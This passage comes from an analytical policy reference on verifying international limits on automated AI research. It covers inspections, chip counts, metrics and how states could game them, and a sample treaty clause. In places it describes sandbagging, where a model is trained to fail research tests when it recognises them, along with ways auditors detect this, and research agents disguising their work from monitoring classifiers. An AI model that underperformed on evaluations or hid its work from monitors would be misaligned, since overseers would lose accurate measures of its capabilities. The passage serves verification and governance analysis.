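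Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials from another country could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. However, the council that approves these visits would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but it would not reveal to the rival what was in the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such a visit, but Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one.

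The draft allows at most 20 visits a year to each country, so a rival needs to know roughly where to look. Suppose the reference project hides its agents in 30 sites, and the country has 3,000 buildings with a similar power supply. Twenty visits to random buildings would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one site. If informants and sales records cut the list to 300 buildings, with all 30 sites still on it, the chance would be about 89%.

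Checking what the chips do is harder than counting them, because monitors that detect training would miss research agents. Scher and colleagues could accept this weakness in 2025 because models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. The weakness is more serious now that Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's research. Scher suggests running automated classifiers over everything the models read and write, as AI companies already do to catch users who ask for help with weapons. But the agents might disguise their work, and the state would have to prove to outsiders that the classifiers covered every chip.

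His more promising idea for hidden projects is for inspectors to review the code of every big training run for undeclared methods. A state can invent new training methods on a small secret cluster, but it will want to train a large model with them in its largest data centres, which are hard to hide. Such reviews would work well for a treaty that bans the research altogether. Under an automation threshold, finding a new method would prove less, because the state could say that its scientists had thought of it, and the inspectors would then have to question the scientists.

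Scher and colleagues provide for interviews and for auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government may sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, which also lets it hear every answer. A scientist who has seen a colleague punished for talking will choose words carefully. Written assurances are even weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues propose that five or more employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden research is under way, but concede that this would not work against a highly competent adversary.

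No single check is reliable, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines several layers, some built into the chips, some in equipment around them and some that rely on people. To cheat, a state would have to get past all of them at once. But a chip that inspectors don't know about escapes the hardware layers, so only the layers that rely on people could reveal it.

### The limit of counting chips

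Suppose a state owns 5 million accelerators. The figure is invented, but the argument depends only on it being large. If a rival can count them to within 10%, the count could miss up to 500,000. The reference project's agents need 30,000, or 0.6% of the total, so the state could hide sixteen such fleets within the margin of error.

To notice one missing fleet of 30,000 accelerators, the count would have to be accurate to about 0.6%. For a state with only 300,000 accelerators, 10% accuracy would be enough, because the fleet would be 10% of the total. As a country builds more data centres, a rival's count has to become more accurate to detect a missing fleet of the same size. Scher and colleagues similarly write that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

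Counting more carefully helps with honest errors, which tend to cancel out when a rival compares several sources, but deliberate omissions don't cancel out. If 5% of the state's accelerators wore out each year, it would retire 250,000, and it could acquire its hidden fleet in a single year by falsely reporting 12% of them, or 30,000, as scrap. An inspector would have to watch nearly all of the retired accelerators being destroyed to rule this out.

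A gap in the chip count is also weak evidence that a state is hiding chips. Every large country will have a gap, because warehouses hold spare chips, companies go bankrupt and dealers keep bad records.

Hidden agents still have to test their ideas, and the project uses 40,000 accelerators for training and experiments. This would help a rival monitor the project if most experiments were large. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. A hidden fleet could run thousands of experiments of that size on a small part of its own chips. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so the project would eventually need a big cluster to find out which ones work at scale. How much this would slow the project is unknown, because researchers disagree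 about how far computing power limits AI research.

The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests, which the parties could not reliably detect. An agreement on AI research could similarly leave out whatever nobody can count, but the exception would then include 30,000 agents.

### Runs between inspections

A state that can't hide its chips may still be able to hide what they do during inspections. If inspectors come on a known date every 90 days and stay for two days, the project can pause its research agents during the visit and run customers' requests, or made-up ones, on the same chips. It loses about 2% of its research time.

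Surprise visits with a day's notice are better, but they are designed for checking hardware. Nobody can remove 30,000 accelerators from a guarded building in 24 hours, but an operator can stop the agents and load another model within an hour. Even if all 20 of the year's visits went to the same site and each interrupted the agents for three days, the agents would still work five days out of six. Inspectors would need a continuous record of the chips' activity, which Scher and colleagues require at declared sites, but an undeclared site would have no such record.

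The other approach is to obey the limit at first and then expand research suddenly. Suppose the threshold allows 10,000 research agents, and the project complies by running 10,000 agents and using 50,000 accelerators for customers and 40,000 for training and experiments. It then moves all the customers' accelerators to research overnight. It now has 60,000 agents, which produce 120,000 results a day, up from 20,000. In sixty days they produce 7.2 million results, which would have taken almost a year at the permitted rate. If the threshold used an annual average, the project could even stay within it by running no research agents for the other ten months.

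A sprint on this scale would be easy to notice because millions of customers would lose service on the same day. The state could instead move only 20,000 accelerators and blame the slower responses on high demand. That would triple the number of agents, and the sixty days would produce about six months' worth of permitted results. In either case, experiments might become the bottleneck, since three or six times as many agents would be waiting for the same 40,000 accelerators.

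MIRI describes the general problem as a short distance between acceptable use and breakout. A country that turns a civilian nuclear programme into a weapons programme usually has to enrich uranium or build new plants, which takes time and leaves traces. The reference project already has its chips, model and staff, and needs only an instruction to use them differently. A state can also choose when to start. If it starts the day after filing a chip register, the next isn't due for 90 days, and even an accurate one would show the same chips in the same buildings.

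## Which metrics resist gaming most and least

Chip registers can't show what the chips are doing, and a count of research agents depends on figures the state supplies. Every candidate metric for an automation threshold has one of these faults to some degree.

A metric resists avoidance if a state can't lower the reading by rearranging the work. It resists concealment if the state can't easily hide or falsify the facts behind it. It tracks automation closely if the reading rises when AI takes over research and doesn't change with other factors, such as the size of the company. A drafter needs all three, because even a metric that can't be faked is useless if it rises whenever business improves.

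### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues have published the fullest set of metrics, written for companies, governments and outside researchers who want to know how far automation has gone. Ten of the fourteen metrics concern how much of the research AI does, and the other four concern oversight.

| Metric | What a company would record | Bears on how much AI does | Ease of collection |
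|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI scores on tests of research tasks | Yes | High |
| Human and AI comparisons | Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Yes | Moderate |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | No | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency of models to deceive or sabotage | No | High |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Yes | Moderate to high |
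| Staff views | Speed-up that researchers report | Yes | High |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in major choices | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity | Yes | Moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output, by type of review | No | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | No | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Yes | Moderate to high |
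| Compute distribution | Compute used for each activity | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Yes | High |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human review | Yes | Moderate to high |

The last column shows how easily a willing company could produce the figure. A finance department that can calculate the capital share in an afternoon can adjust it just as quickly. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the companies' figures. A state that fears sabotage has a stronger reason than any company to understate automation.

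They also warn that many of the metrics lag, so there may be little time to intervene once a reading looks alarming. Bodkin and colleagues add that the set has no trigger values. It doesn't indicate whether a capital share of 70% is dangerous or ordinary.

### Records of what people do

Human approval is the easiest metric to game, because a laboratory can satisfy it by signing in batches. It also barely tracks automation, since a laboratory whose staff write all their own code collects signatures too.

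Permission lists resist gaming somewhat better. If a project lets its agents start large training runs without human approval, it has delegated an important decision, and the list would record that. But Chan and colleagues point out that managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without looking. An assessor could check the settings in the software that enforces the permissions, since these are harder to fake than a document describing them. The settings would show whether an agent needs someone to click "approve", but not whether that person reads the request.

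Outsiders can estimate researcher headcount because many researchers list their jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, though a state could order its researchers to stop listing theirs. Headcount is also misleading when it matters most. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable while AI only assists, so a company could keep all its researchers, or hire more, until agents take over the last human task.

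Time records have a similar weakness. A shift from writing code to checking AI output would be strong evidence of automation, but a change in company priorities can also change how people spend their hours. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can do the research. A fully automated project could comply with any limit on human researchers because it wouldn't need them.

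### Records of what AI does

The share of code that AI writes rises early and then stops being informative. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues cited a share of 50% for new code at Google, and by October it was at least 75%. Once the share passes 95%, it can't be used to tell a laboratory whose people choose every experiment from one whose people choose none. A laboratory can also lower it easily. If agents write 900,000 lines in a month and people write 100,000, the AI share is 90%. If staff then add 800,000 lines of machine-generated settings files under their own names, the share drops to 50%.

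The share of tasks that AI performs is closer to what a threshold is meant to capture, but it changes little at the most important point, when AI takes over the last human tasks. Chan and colleagues describe research that AI has largely automated but that still depends on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. If people do one of the reference project's 60 tasks, the automated share is 98%. When agents take over that task too, the share rises by less than two points, but research might speed up enormously.

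Epoch AI's scale of autonomy tracks automation very closely, because its top level nearly defines what the threshold should detect. But someone at the lab assigns the rating, and adding one click of human approval can lower a task's rating by a level.

Chan and colleagues' survey of high-stakes decisions addresses the last human task more directly by asking the people who launch training runs or divide compute among teams what AI contributed, for example whether they adopted its recommendation almost unchanged. The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, even if no ministry orders them to.

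### Money, chips and power

Padding the capital share is expensive, which makes it a better metric than headcount. But the share also rises for reasons unrelated to automation. Chan and colleagues mention bigger training runs, changes in chip prices and waste. If the reference project spent $1 billion a year renting 50,000 more accelerators for training, its capital share would rise from 58% to 71%, even though the same people would be doing the same research.

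Total compute and electricity use are the hardest metrics to game. Relabelling work doesn't change how many accelerators a company has, and a large data centre is difficult to hide. But these metrics only measure how much research a project could do, so a cloud company with 100,000 accelerators and no research would get the same reading as the reference project.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, shows how loosely compute and research speed may be connected. In the model:

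**pace of research = research productivity of the AI × (compute used for research)^ε**

The paper sets ε at one half, so a project needs four times the compute to double its pace. It also assumes that research productivity rises tenfold between when AI automates all coding and when it outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, that transition takes 18 months.

Compute doubles every six months in the model, so it grows eightfold in 18 months, which alone would make research about 2.8 times as fast. With the tenfold gain from better AI, research would be about 28 times as fast. The paper's figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a rival that watched only chips and power would miss most of the acceleration. *The Closing Window* adds a more speculative worry, that a far more efficient kind of AI could make limits on training compute obsolete.

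Agent compute falls between the records and the physical measures in resistance to gaming. Agents can't work without accelerators, so their compute use rises as they take over research, but an assessor needs records to know which accelerators are running them.

### Test scores and unreleased models

Signing off on, splitting, relabelling or moving work does not change what a model can do on a test of research tasks. But the score measures only potential, so a state that keeps a capable model idle gets the same result as one that runs 30,000 copies of it. Chan and colleagues list other weaknesses: most tests cover software engineering rather than the choice of ideas, models soon reach the maximum score, and results depend on the tools the tester gives the model.

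A state can cheat by making its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The state could train the model to fail research tasks when the model recognises a test, or give it poor tools.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests two ways for auditors to detect sandbagging. They can give the model a short round of extra training (fine-tuning) on research tasks. A model that already has the skill should recover it with little practice, while one without it would need much more. Auditors can also have AI systems read the laboratory's research for signs that someone trained the model to fail. Both methods require access to the model and the laboratory's records, which a state is unlikely to give a rival.

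An even simpler trick is to submit a weaker model. A laboratory's best research model is usually its newest, which may not be public yet. Bodkin and colleagues note that companies used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models nobody outside could use. A rival that tests the models it can buy therefore learns only a lower bound on what the laboratory can do. The state can widen the gap between public and internal models by telling its laboratories to delay releases, though this would lose them some revenue.

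### Speed-up and the pace of progress

Several proposed thresholds depend on how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is to compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" threshold is an effect equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. AI Futures Project uses a milestone called Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. The first threshold of Clymer and colleagues also depends on how much AI speeds up research.

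These definitions track what people worry about, but each requires a comparison with something nobody can observe, such as how fast a company would have worked without its agents. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, could give only a wide range, and a state that wanted a low figure could quote the bottom of a similar range. Staff surveys have their own bias, because people who are used to AI tools may stop noticing how much the tools help.

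Outsiders can estimate the pace of AI progress by testing each new model as it appears, and none of the four manoeuvres changes that pace. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global talks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026).

The pace of progress can change while the level of automation stays the same. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute a given score requires each year, but concede that this figure can't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety and security reasons, which would slow its progress without returning any work to people.

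Copying distorts the reading in the other direction. AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months, but thinks much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models. A country that is behind could therefore advance quickly with little automated research of its own.

### The pacing proposals

In 2026 several people proposed rules for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI research enough for safety work to keep up. Most of these rules are for companies under one government, but each relies on a metric that could also be used in a threshold agreed between states.

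AI Futures Project would cap the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, by setting minimums for other uses. In its example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. The reference project could then use only 5,000 accelerators to improve its models, compared with up to 70,000 now.

A company might pass off research as customer service or safety work. For the safety portion, AI Futures Project would make companies publish their code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety portion to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. For the customer portion, companies would agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems or train on customers' data. This would stop an affiliate from returning training data to the laboratory, but a state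 could argue that code is not data and let the affiliate's agents keep writing code for the laboratory.

A second kind of rule delays the use of new models for research. AI Futures Project gives the example of letting AI assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that critics think his proposals wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

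The assumptions in *Agreements Have a Clock* allow a rough estimate of how much such delays would slow research. If capability rose evenly over the 18 months, a model nine months behind would be about a third as productive at research as the newest one. A 90-day wait would leave research at about 68% of full speed, and a 14-day wait at about 94%. The effect would shrink as the rule slowed the development of new models. A state that secretly ignored a nine-month lag could at first do research about three times as fast as one that obeyed it.

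A lag restricts AI research to models above a certain age, and a model's age is easier to define than a level of automation. But a state could declare a model finished and keep improving it under the same name, or run the newest model abroad. AI Futures Project would ideally let companies use new models for testing and safety research, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A lag also doesn't measure automation, because agents running on a nine-month-old model could do all of a project's research.

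A third proposal is the capability checkpoint, at which a developer must meet safety requirements before making its models more capable. AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and adding some private tests to make gaming harder. Checkpoints have the same strengths as any test score and the same weaknesses, including sandbagging and unreleased models.

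The Institute for Progress (IFP) would set thresholds for particular automated research activities that pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources into applications or safety work. These thresholds make activity labels more important, because somebody has to decide which activity each agent is doing.

AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe. Its example is a 1% chance of an irreversible AI takeover per month. It admits that such estimates are subjective and open to pressure, and that the United States and China would struggle to agree on assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game.

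According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), enforcing a compute cap would require a regulator to know how a company classifies its compute, and enforcing a lag would require it to know which model the company's researchers use. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, regards evaluators with employee-like access as the key to verifying any such commitment. Mowshowitz reports that companies have so far given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. AI Futures Project thinks that embedded auditors would be enough for domestic rules, but that rules between states also need checks built into hardware, because a government can tamper with equipment in ways a company probably wouldn't.

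### The metrics against the four manoeuvres

The grades in this table are this reference's judgement, and nobody has tested the metrics against a state. "Fails" means the manoeuvre lowers the reading, or escapes the rule, with little loss. "Partly" means it works but leaves evidence an assessor could find, and "resists" means it barely helps. The grades assume that each threshold covers one company in its own country, without the remedies for splitting, labels and foreign sites. The first column includes padding with idle staff.

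| Metric | Nominal approval | Splitting | Product labels | Moving abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Fails: a click counts | Resists: each part needs a signature | Fails: product work needs none | Fails: the rule stops at the border |
| AI-written code share | Fails: staff add bulk files | Fails: a contractor's agents write the code | Fails: staff delete the AI label | Fails: code arrives without an author |
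| Share of tasks automated | Fails: managers subdivide human tasks | Fails: automated tasks go to a contractor | Fails: automated tasks leave the list | Fails: automated tasks leave the country |
| Self-rated autonomy | Fails: a click lowers the level | Resists: each stage keeps its rating | Fails: nobody rates product work | Fails: nobody rates foreign work |
| Permission lists | Fails: the list requires only a click | Partly: a contractor keeps its own list | Partly: other agents install the code | Partly: agents still need access to chips at home |
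| Headcount and time use | Fails: trainees are cheap | Partly: an assessor can add up staff | Fails: product staff become researchers | Resists: researchers stay at home |
| Capital share | Partly: idle staff cost money | Partly: chips can move to another company's books | Fails: compute becomes a subscription | Fails: a foreign firm pays for the chips |
| Agent compute | Resists: signatures use no chips | Partly: an assessor can add up the parts | Fails: agents become customer service | Fails: only agents at home count |
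| Total compute and power | Resists: staff don't change the chips | Partly: an assessor can add up sites | Resists: every chip counts | Partly: the chips still exist elsewhere |
| Performance on research tasks | Resists: the model is the same | Resists: the parts share one model | Partly: a model can be "unfinished" | Partly: the best model can stay abroad |
| Measured speed-up | Partly: idle staff distort output per person | Partly: evaluators see one part | Partly: some gains count as product work | Partly: agents abroad go unexamined |
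| Pace of AI progress | Resists: idle staff don't slow the models | Resists: the parts share their results | Resists: new models show the gains | Resists: the results come home |
| Compute cap on capabilities research | Resists: signatures use no chips | Partly: an assessor can add up the parts | Fails: research becomes customer service | Fails: only chips at home count |
| Lag on new models | Resists: approval doesn't age a model | Fails: a contractor uses the new model | Partly: testing may be exempt | Fails: the new model runs abroad |
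| Capability checkpoint | Resists: the model is the same | Resists: the parts share one model | Partly: a model can be "unfinished" | Partly: the best model can stay abroad |

Pace is the only metric that resists all four manoeuvres, and a state can still hide it by holding back its best models.

### All four manoeuvres at once

A determined state would combine the manoeuvres. Suppose the reference project moves 20,000 of its 30,000 agent accelerators abroad and relabels the other 10,000 as product use. It splits the 80,000 accelerators left at home equally among four companies, hires 1,000 nominal researchers for $0.2 billion a year, and has its directors approve every result in batches.

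The last column shows a project that instead automates openly, dismissing 600 of its 1,000 researchers and moving 20,000 accelerators from customers to research agents. A useful metric would change in that column and stay the same in the previous column.

| Reading | Reference project | After the four manoeuvres | After open automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of accelerators at home | 30% | 0% | 50% |
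| Accelerators at home | 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Power at home | 150 MW | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Accelerators under common control | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Capital share | 58% | 54% | 82% |

Agent compute responds strongly to real automation, but it is also the easiest reading here to erase by gaming. Headcount also responds to both automation and gaming. Total accelerators stay at 100,000 in every column, assuming the assessor counts rented chips, so the state can't game the figure and a rival can't learn anything about automation from it.

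The capital share looks like the best compromise as long as the research budget includes all the agents' accelerators, since 1,000 extra salaries then lower it by only four points. If the 10,000 relabelled accelerators move to the product budget, the share falls to 50%. If a foreign partner also pays for the 20,000 abroad, it falls to 40%, because only $0.8 billion of the remaining $2 billion goes to compute.

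Combining the manoeuvres also makes each one harder to notice. If the project relabelled all 30,000 agents, its reported customer accelerators would double and revenue per customer accelerator would halve. Relabelling only 10,000 would lower that figure by a quarter, which is easier to explain away. The extra staff would mislead a rival who had correctly estimated the number of agents, because 2,000 researchers would have up to 16 minutes for each result instead of eight.

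The pace of progress would probably not expose the project either. The state admits to using 40,000 accelerators for research but uses 70,000. If pace rises with the square root of compute, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the project would advance about 32% faster than its declared compute could explain, a gap smaller than METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's speed-up.

### The ranking

The table lists the metrics from most to least resistant to gaming. The grades are this reference's own judgement and assume that the assessor adds up organisations under common control, includes chips abroad and counts agents by what they do. The wider comparison only partly fits the expected pattern, in which metrics that are easy to relabel track automation closely, while physical ones resist relabelling but measure only capacity. The combined case does fit it.

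| Metric | Resists avoidance | Resists concealment | Tracks automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute and power | High | Medium | Low |
| Pace of AI progress | High | Medium | Low |
| Performance on research tasks, capability checkpoints | High | Low | Medium |
| Agent compute | Medium | Medium | High |
| Compute cap on capabilities research | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Measured speed-up | Medium | Low | High |
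| Capital share | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Lag on new models | Medium | Low | Low |
| Permission lists | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Headcount and time use | Low | Medium | Low |
| Self-rated autonomy | Low | Low | High |
| Share of tasks automated | Low | Low | Medium |
| AI-written code share | Low | Low | Low |
| Human approval | Low | Low | Low |

No metric gets a high grade for both avoidance and tracking. Automation depends on who decides and who does the work, and counting chips can't show either. Evidence about who decided has to come from records or people, and the state can influence both.

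Human approval and the AI-written code share, at the bottom of the table, don't show the expected trade-off between resisting gaming and tracking automation. Both are easy to game and track automation badly, so a drafter who chose either would give up resistance to gaming without measuring automation any better. Test scores don't fit the pattern either, because relabelling the work doesn't change them even though they aren't physical.

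Agent compute is the only metric without a low grade, and it gains the most from careful wording. But a given amount of compute may support more research over time. If better software let each accelerator run two agents instead of one, a project could double its number of agents without increasing its measured agent compute. Under the assumptions in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same 10,000 accelerators could eventually do ten times as much research.

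## How to write the threshold and judge an unclear case

A threshold based on agent compute has to specify whose agents count, what they do, where they run and over what period. The drafter can define research agents by their use and add up all their compute under common control, in any country. The first trigger is a count of accelerators, and a state that exceeds it has to explain itself. The second trigger is a test of whether people direct the research. The limit also needs a date on which it changes.

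### A sample clause

The numbers suit the reference project, and a real drafter would have to argue for others.

1. **Research agents.** A research agent is an AI system that works over many steps on building, testing or improving an AI model, whatever its operator calls it. Each new version of a model is a separate model.
2. **Projects.** Organisations form one project if the same people direct their research or if they share unreleased models, code or results. An agent belongs to the project that directs its work. A project's accelerators count wherever they are and whoever owns them.
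3. **First trigger.** A project passes the first trigger if it uses more than 10,000 accelerators on average over any seven days, leaving out those that its state has shown to be doing something other than running research agents.
4. **Explanation.** The state then has 30 days to show that people direct the research.
5. **Second trigger.** The project passes the second trigger if independent auditors choose 17 pieces of its research and the people responsible cannot explain five or more of them, or if no refusal by a person has changed the research. If the state refuses the audit, other states may respond as if the project had passed, but not with sabotage.
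6. **Avoidance.** If an arrangement lowers the count but leaves the research much as it was, other states may count as if the arrangement did not exist.
7. **Revision.** The limit of 10,000 halves every six months unless the states agree on another figure.

Under the third article, the state must prove what its chips are doing, because a rival may be able to count the chips but cannot see how they are being used. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* of 1979, known as SALT II, has a similar rule for bombers. Every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months to give such features to 31 Myasishchev aircraft it used as tankers. Accelerators have no such visible features, so a state would have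 to offer activity records and samples of customer traffic instead.

A cloud company with poor records could pass the first trigger without having automated anything, but this is tolerable because the only consequence is a demand for an explanation. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also has a middle band, in which training runs need approval and monitoring but are not banned. If one state announces the clause without its rival's agreement, the rival has no duty to explain anything. The first state can only warn that it will count the rival's silence as evidence against it.

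The seventh article is necessary because a fixed limit loosens as agents improve. One of the models discussed earlier assumes that accelerators can each do ten times as much research after 18 months, so each one's output doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, an unchanged limit would permit more than four times as much research after a year. Halving the limit every six months would roughly cancel this growth, but after two years the limit would be 625 accelerators, which many ordinary firms exceed. The states would therefore have to negotiate a replacement. SALT II also lowered its limit on a fixed date, from 2,400 missile launchers and bombers to 2,250 in 1981, and was due to end in December 1985.

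Even six months may be too long. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that full automation could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. The estimate rests on limited data and assumes that no other bottleneck appears.

### The reference project under the clause

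The reference project has 100,000 accelerators. Its state can show that 40,000 do training and experiments and that 30,000 serve customers. The remaining 30,000 are three times the limit, so the state has to explain what they are used for. It produces the directors' signatures, and the auditors choose their 17 pieces of research. At least five failures are almost certain if the staff can explain only half of the project's work, and very unlikely if they can explain 95% of it. In the second case, the matter would probably end there.

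If the state combined all four manoeuvres as before, a simpler clause barring any company from running more than 10,000 research agents in the country without human approval would give a reading of zero.

| Manoeuvre | Article that applies | What the rival still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Batch approval and nominal researchers | 5: signatures and headcount don't matter | Whether the staff understand the work |
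| Four companies | 2: shared results make them one project | That they share results |
| 10,000 agents relabelled as products | 3: the state has to show real customers | Whether the customers are genuine |
| 20,000 agents abroad | 2: accelerators count in any country | Whose agents they are |

With all of that information, the rival counts 30,000 again. If it misses the agents abroad, it sees 80,000 accelerators at home. The state accounts for 70,000 of them, which leaves exactly 10,000, so the project does not exceed a limit of 10,000. Lowering the limit would not help much, because the state could move a few thousand more agents. But the state now has to hide the foreign agents, which it could have run openly under the simpler clause.

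A state needs to evade only one of the two triggers to avoid the heavier responses, and hiding agents is probably easier than coaching 800 people to explain the agents' work. The first trigger should therefore be low, which is acceptable as long as passing it leads only to questions.

### Substance over form

The sixth article is an anti-avoidance clause, which judges an arrangement by its substance when its form seems chosen to escape the rule. Courts developed the idea in tax law. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned. She would have owed tax on a dividend if the company had given them to her directly, so she set up a second company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She received the shares and claimed the lighter tax treatment given to corporate reorganisations. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court accepted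 that she had followed the steps in the statute, but held that an operation with no business purpose was not a reorganisation.

In 2010 Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code. Where it applies, a transaction has to change the taxpayer's economic position meaningfully, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The sample clause uses only the first requirement, since a rival can hardly prove a foreign government's purpose. The assessor would check whether anything about the four companies changed apart from the count. The same managers still choose the work and the agents still share a model, so the split has no substance. If each company had stopped sharing results and chosen its own research, the assessor would have to treat them as four projects.

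States have agreed to such clauses before. In SALT II, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The words about other states would cover agents in Malaysia, and "in any other manner" would cover nearly any other way around the treaty.

### When no court can decide

The main objection to such a broad rule is that a hostile government could say almost any arrangement "leaves the research much as it was", including a merger of two laboratories or a joint institute with an ally. A taxpayer who thinks the authorities have stretched an anti-avoidance rule can go to court. Under the general anti-abuse rule that Britain adopted in 2013, officials must also ask an independent panel for its opinion before they act. Between states, the deterrer writes the threshold, gathers the evidence, decides whether a rival has crossed it and imposes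 the penalty. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed controls at home by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. A government could also abuse a threshold to slow a rival's whole industry.

Even a precisely worded threshold can leave unclear cases. SALT II let each side test one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and it defined "new" partly as a difference of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the payload). The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new missile, the SS-25. Moscow called it a permitted update of the older SS-13, and the two governments argued over how much the older missile could carry. The treaty sent ambiguous cases to a joint commission for discussion, but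 neither side could overrule the other there.

The US Senate never ratified the treaty, though both governments had agreed to observe it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treaties*. In 1985 Reagan said he would have to decide whether to join Moscow "in violating the restraints". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports that he then promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union showed comparable restraint, and Moscow accused Washington of "crawling" out of the treaty. Each government was judging both its own conduct and the other's.

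A drafter can still limit the damage. In the sample clause, a finding of avoidance only changes the count, so a deterrer cannot use the finding to justify a response while the corrected count is below 10,000. The deterrer should also have to publish which organisations it added together, give its reasons and wait for an answer. A panel from third countries could then give an opinion, as Britain's tax panel does. A government determined to attack would ignore that opinion, but the allies whose support it needed might take it seriously.

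### Precise limits against general standards

With a precise limit, such as 10,000 accelerators, both sides know in advance what is allowed, and a deterrer who attacks a project with 6,000 cannot easily claim to have applied the limit. But an evader also knows exactly where to stop, as Nvidia's chip designers did under the 600-gigabyte rule. A general standard, such as "people must direct the research", is harder to design around and goes out of date more slowly, but somebody has to apply it fairly.

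Hendrycks and Khoja favour some generality. They point out that words like "reasonable" work well in law, and describe tax law as particularly fragile and one of the few areas without such standards. This is overstated, since *Gregory* and the British rule are general standards in tax law. Their wider point still holds, because legislators and judges added those standards after detailed rules had proved easy to avoid. But "reasonable" has a usable meaning because judges have applied it in thousands of cases, and nobody has yet decided a case about automated research.

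A more concrete red line becomes more "decoupled" from the risk, according to a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The researcher was describing a trade-off and called the difficulty "an inherent struggle". A vague line has the opposite fault. Another participant doubted that anyone could verify compliance at all. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025.

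The abstract describes participants as split on red lines, while the conclusion describes them as sceptical. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. One objection was that a limit set now might look "pretty silly" later, which is an argument for a revision date. The best defence of precise limits came from a former researcher at a leading AI company, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The sample was not random, and one researcher developed the categories alone. The study also shows how easily wording can change when quoted. Its introduction quotes the International Dialogues' sentence as requiring "explicit human approval" but omits "and assistance", although the interview questions include the full phrase.

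The sample clause uses a general standard to decide what to count and a precise figure to decide whether the count is too high. Some vagueness is acceptable when the deterrer would only respond with a question, but before attacking a data centre it should have to show that the project passed a figure both sides knew.

### How much one alarm proves

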